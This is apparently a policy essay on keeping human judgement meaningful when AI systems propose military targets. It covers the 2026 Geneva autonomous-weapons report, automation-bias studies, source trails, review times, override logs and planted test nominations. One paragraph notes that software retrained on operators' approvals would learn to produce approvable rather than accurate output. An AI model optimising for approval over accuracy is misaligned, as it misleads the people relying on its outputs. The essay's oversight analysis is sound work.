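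The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and says that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that it lost its references to design, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying The Washington Post, says that negotiators also removed a requirement that a human verify targets selected by AI before a strike.

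That requirement and the one on traceability would have been the most useful precedents for decision-support systems. It is less clear what happened to the clause on automation bias. In a submission during the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias. Its later list of deletions doesn't mention them, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the December wording survived.

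According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" in the final text means a group that the personnel "have themselves determined". A weapon that attacks only such a group appears to fall outside the definition. Suppose software assembles a group of forty vehicles and a commander approves it in twenty seconds. If that counts as determining the group, cursory approval is enough to take the weapon outside the rules. Otherwise, someone must specify how much review is required. So even a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would have to address the quality of human approval.

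In November, the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but states did not agree to negotiate a treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief said a binding instrument was still possible. It also reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. Russia had already told a preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms of human control for themselves, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

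Specialists quoted in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?* objected to the scope of the talks. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out uses such as target generation. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked what supervision would ensure that operators exercise their own judgement. They are right about the gap, but states can fill it without a treaty. Any army could copy the December draft's clauses on testing, interfaces and automation bias into its own targeting manual and apply them to software that only advises.

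### American practice in 2026

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. It also requires the department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which stop suppliers from imposing their own limits. These terms don't settle how much checking an operator must do before relying on the product.

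The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, took up that question at a hearing on 16 September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' testimony that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission can publicise a problem but cannot pass legislation, so the hearing imposed no new duty on the Pentagon.

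### Judging first, and seeing how sure the software is

Some researchers agree with the witnesses' point. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that simply placing a human in front of a machine does not reduce the risk and can create a false sense of security. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. They conclude that training, design and procedures can all reduce automation bias. There is less evidence for particular designs, and the best of it comes from civilian tasks.

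One design makes the analyst record her own answer before she sees the software's, so she knows if she later changes her mind. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from an AI. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of it did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an army that chooses software by operators' preferences may choose a design that protects their judgement less.

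Answering first doesn't always work, since most people in the robot experiments still changed their answers when the robot contradicted them. It is also hard to do with a target list, because the analyst knows that the software chose every name on it. She could read the file without the score, but the software would still have selected the facts in it. The measure takes a few minutes per case. An army could save some of that time by asking for a written reason only when she changes her answer in favour of an attack.

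*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two other ways to slow an operator down at the right moment. A "reflection machine" questions the operator's reasoning, for example by asking what the man in the farmyard would look like if he were digging. A "defeater" is a reason to doubt the conclusion, such as the fact that the label "rifle" is based on a single blurred frame. The defeater would probably stay effective for longer because it gives the operator new information, whereas many people would start reusing their earlier answers after being questioned many times.

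Calibrated uncertainty estimates let the operator see which outputs need the most checking. Each estimate has to describe cases like the one on her screen. Tom, who approved the strike on the plumbers, knew only the average error rate, which was far lower than the rate for people carrying tubes. "Wrong in 6 of 15 similar cases" would have been much more useful to him, and it would also have shown how few cases the estimate rested on. The West Point results suggest that soldiers can use this kind of information.

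The main difficulty in measuring a system's accuracy is establishing whether its past labels were right, because after a strike an army often doesn't know whom it killed. Accuracy figures from one district may also be wrong in the next. Where the system hasn't been tested, the display should read "not tested here", which is more useful than a false percentage.

### Sources and the unfiltered picture

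A source trail links every claim in a summary to the original record and shows the record's date and whether a person or a machine wrote it. It could have shown commanders that the report on the Chinese ship came from a chatbot, and how old the record of the school in Minab was. It should also show when several reports come from the same intercept.

Neither case shows whether the measure works, because nobody knows whether busy officers would have followed the links. Checking a few claims at random gives weak protection. If 2 of the 20 claims in a summary have no support and a commander checks 5 at random, he has only a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. He would do better to check the two or three claims on which the decision to attack depends. The officer who reads the summary may also lack permission to see a classified source.

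Access to the unfiltered feed lets the operator remove the labels, widen the picture and watch what happened before the clip began. Mara would have seen the two men buying their pipes. This addresses omission, which a confidence figure can't reveal because software can't report uncertainty about a child it never detected. But a clear view isn't always enough, as the Australian cadets' mistakes about the camera showed. An unfiltered feed also takes up bandwidth and attention, and there may be no feed of a man who appears only in phone records. The analyst assessing him needs to see the records that suggest he isn't a fighter, including those left out of the score.

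### Time, training and records

A minimum review time keeps the "approve" button locked until the analyst has had the file open for, say, ten minutes. She can reject or postpone at any moment. The rule protects her from a superior who wants faster approvals, because she cannot give them. The rule doesn't make her think, and people in the robot experiments followed bad advice even without a time limit. Sixty nominations at ten minutes each take ten hours, so an army working eight-hour shifts must add a second reviewer or let twelve nominations wait until the next day.

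Training on failures means letting operators experience the software's mistakes before lives depend on noticing them. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since a warning that a machine can err is abstract to people who haven't seen it happen.

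Poor training can teach people to satisfy the software. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes "Major Plato", a simulation based on a language model that officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University used for a semester. Some learned to produce words such as "proportionality" whether or not they suited the situation, apparently because the system seemed to reward them. Others gave more careful reasons over time, and several referred to the simulation when they explained decisions in later field exercises. The study didn't compare these cadets with similar ones who hadn't used it, so it can't show which effect was larger. Its advice that instructors should grade cadets on their reasons rather than their agreement with the AI is still sound.

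Even good training has limits. In its summary of Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's findings, their research centre, CSET at Georgetown University, warns that accidents can still happen despite an organisation's efforts, especially when people are under stress.

Records of overrides show how operators use the system after training. The log should include what the screen displayed, which evidence the operator opened, what she decided and why. If one shift rejects 12% of nominations and the next rejects none, someone should find out whether the difference comes from the lists or the reviewers. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls for after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate failures. One advantage of a board outside the chain of command is that it can examine the workload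 as well as the operator.

Logs can also do harm. An operator who expects investigators to use the log against her may record reasons meant to protect herself, and a commander may treat every override as disobedience. Developers who retrain the display on approvals would train it to produce output that operators approve, whether or not the output is accurate. They should retrain it only on decisions that somebody has checked against the facts.

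### Planted false nominations

A low rejection rate could mean that the list is excellent or that the reviewer is careless. An army can tell these apart by adding nominations it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. This tests screeners and may also keep them alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer who almost never sees a false nomination may likewise stop noticing them.

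Suppose a reviewer sees 60 nominations a day, of which three (5%) are planted. If she has a 50% chance of spotting each planted one, independently of the others, she misses all three on 12.5% of days (0.5³). The next table compares her with a colleague who spots 90%.

| Planted nominations caught in a day | Reviewer who spots 50% | Reviewer who spots 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| One | 37.5% | 2.7% |
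| Two | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| All three | 12.5% | 72.9% |

One day's results don't reliably show which reviewer is better. The weaker reviewer gets a perfect score on one day in eight, and the stronger one misses at least one planted nomination on more than a quarter of days. After twenty days, each has reviewed 60 planted nominations. The weaker reviewer will usually have caught between 22 and 38 of them and the stronger one between 49 and 59, so the army can tell them apart.

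The test can also estimate how many real mistakes got through. Suppose that over those twenty days the weaker reviewer catches half the planted nominations and correctly rejects 12 real nominations. If the real mistakes were about as hard to spot as the planted ones, she caught about half of them and missed roughly 12. A commander needs this estimate and cannot get it from a log of rejections alone. The true number is higher if the planted nominations were easier to spot than the real mistakes.

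A reviewer who rejects everything would score perfectly, so the army also has to include nominations it has independently confirmed and count how many of them she wrongly rejects. This guards against algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

Someone could attack a target planted to test the reviewer. A barrier outside the reviewer's control must therefore stop every planted nomination after she answers, and none may enter the intelligence databases, where another analyst could mistake it for a real report. Testing reviewers on old cases in a copy of the queue would be safer, although they might recognise the drill and try harder than usual.

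Reviewers would know that tests occur, learn the truth about each false nomination as soon as they had answered, and never act on it in the field. This distinguishes the tests from the display that invents civilians, although both show the army's own people false information. Knowing that some nominations are false also gives reviewers a reason to look more carefully at the real ones.

### The objection that delay costs lives

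All of these measures take time or people, and soldiers can die while an analyst reviews the evidence. If a mortar crew fires at a village every two minutes, a ten-minute review may allow five more rounds. An army that checks carefully could also lose to one that doesn't, and its defeat might harm civilians more than the mistakes it avoided by checking.

The objection is correct for some decisions. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to stop the system does not have time to look through a trail of sources. Commanders have to make the useful judgements earlier, when they decide where the crew may use automatic settings and which friendly aircraft will be nearby.

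Most target lists leave time for careful review. The school in Minab had probably been on American lists for years, and it was not going to move. An army can sort proposed targets by how soon the opportunity to strike will disappear and how many people a mistake would kill, then reserve short reviews for urgent cases. It should set these criteria before the fighting starts, because every target tends to seem urgent during a campaign.

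Two reviewers can also check nominations in parallel, so the second review adds no delay. If each misses half of the false nominations and they work independently, only a quarter get past both. But they would have to work from different material, since two people who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake.

Software can do part of the checking, for example by looking for contradictory evidence before the analyst opens the file. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. He authorised them to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. This is only one person's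 recollection, but it suggests that AI could help operators question a target sooner, as well as attack faster.

Staffing is the remaining difficulty, but the reductions claimed for Maven suggest that armies could spare enough reviewers. Twenty people using it reportedly did work that took more than 2,000 in 2003. If an army assigned 100 of the 1,980 people freed to review 1,000 proposed strikes a day, each reviewer would have ten files and could spend 48 minutes on each in an eight-hour shift.
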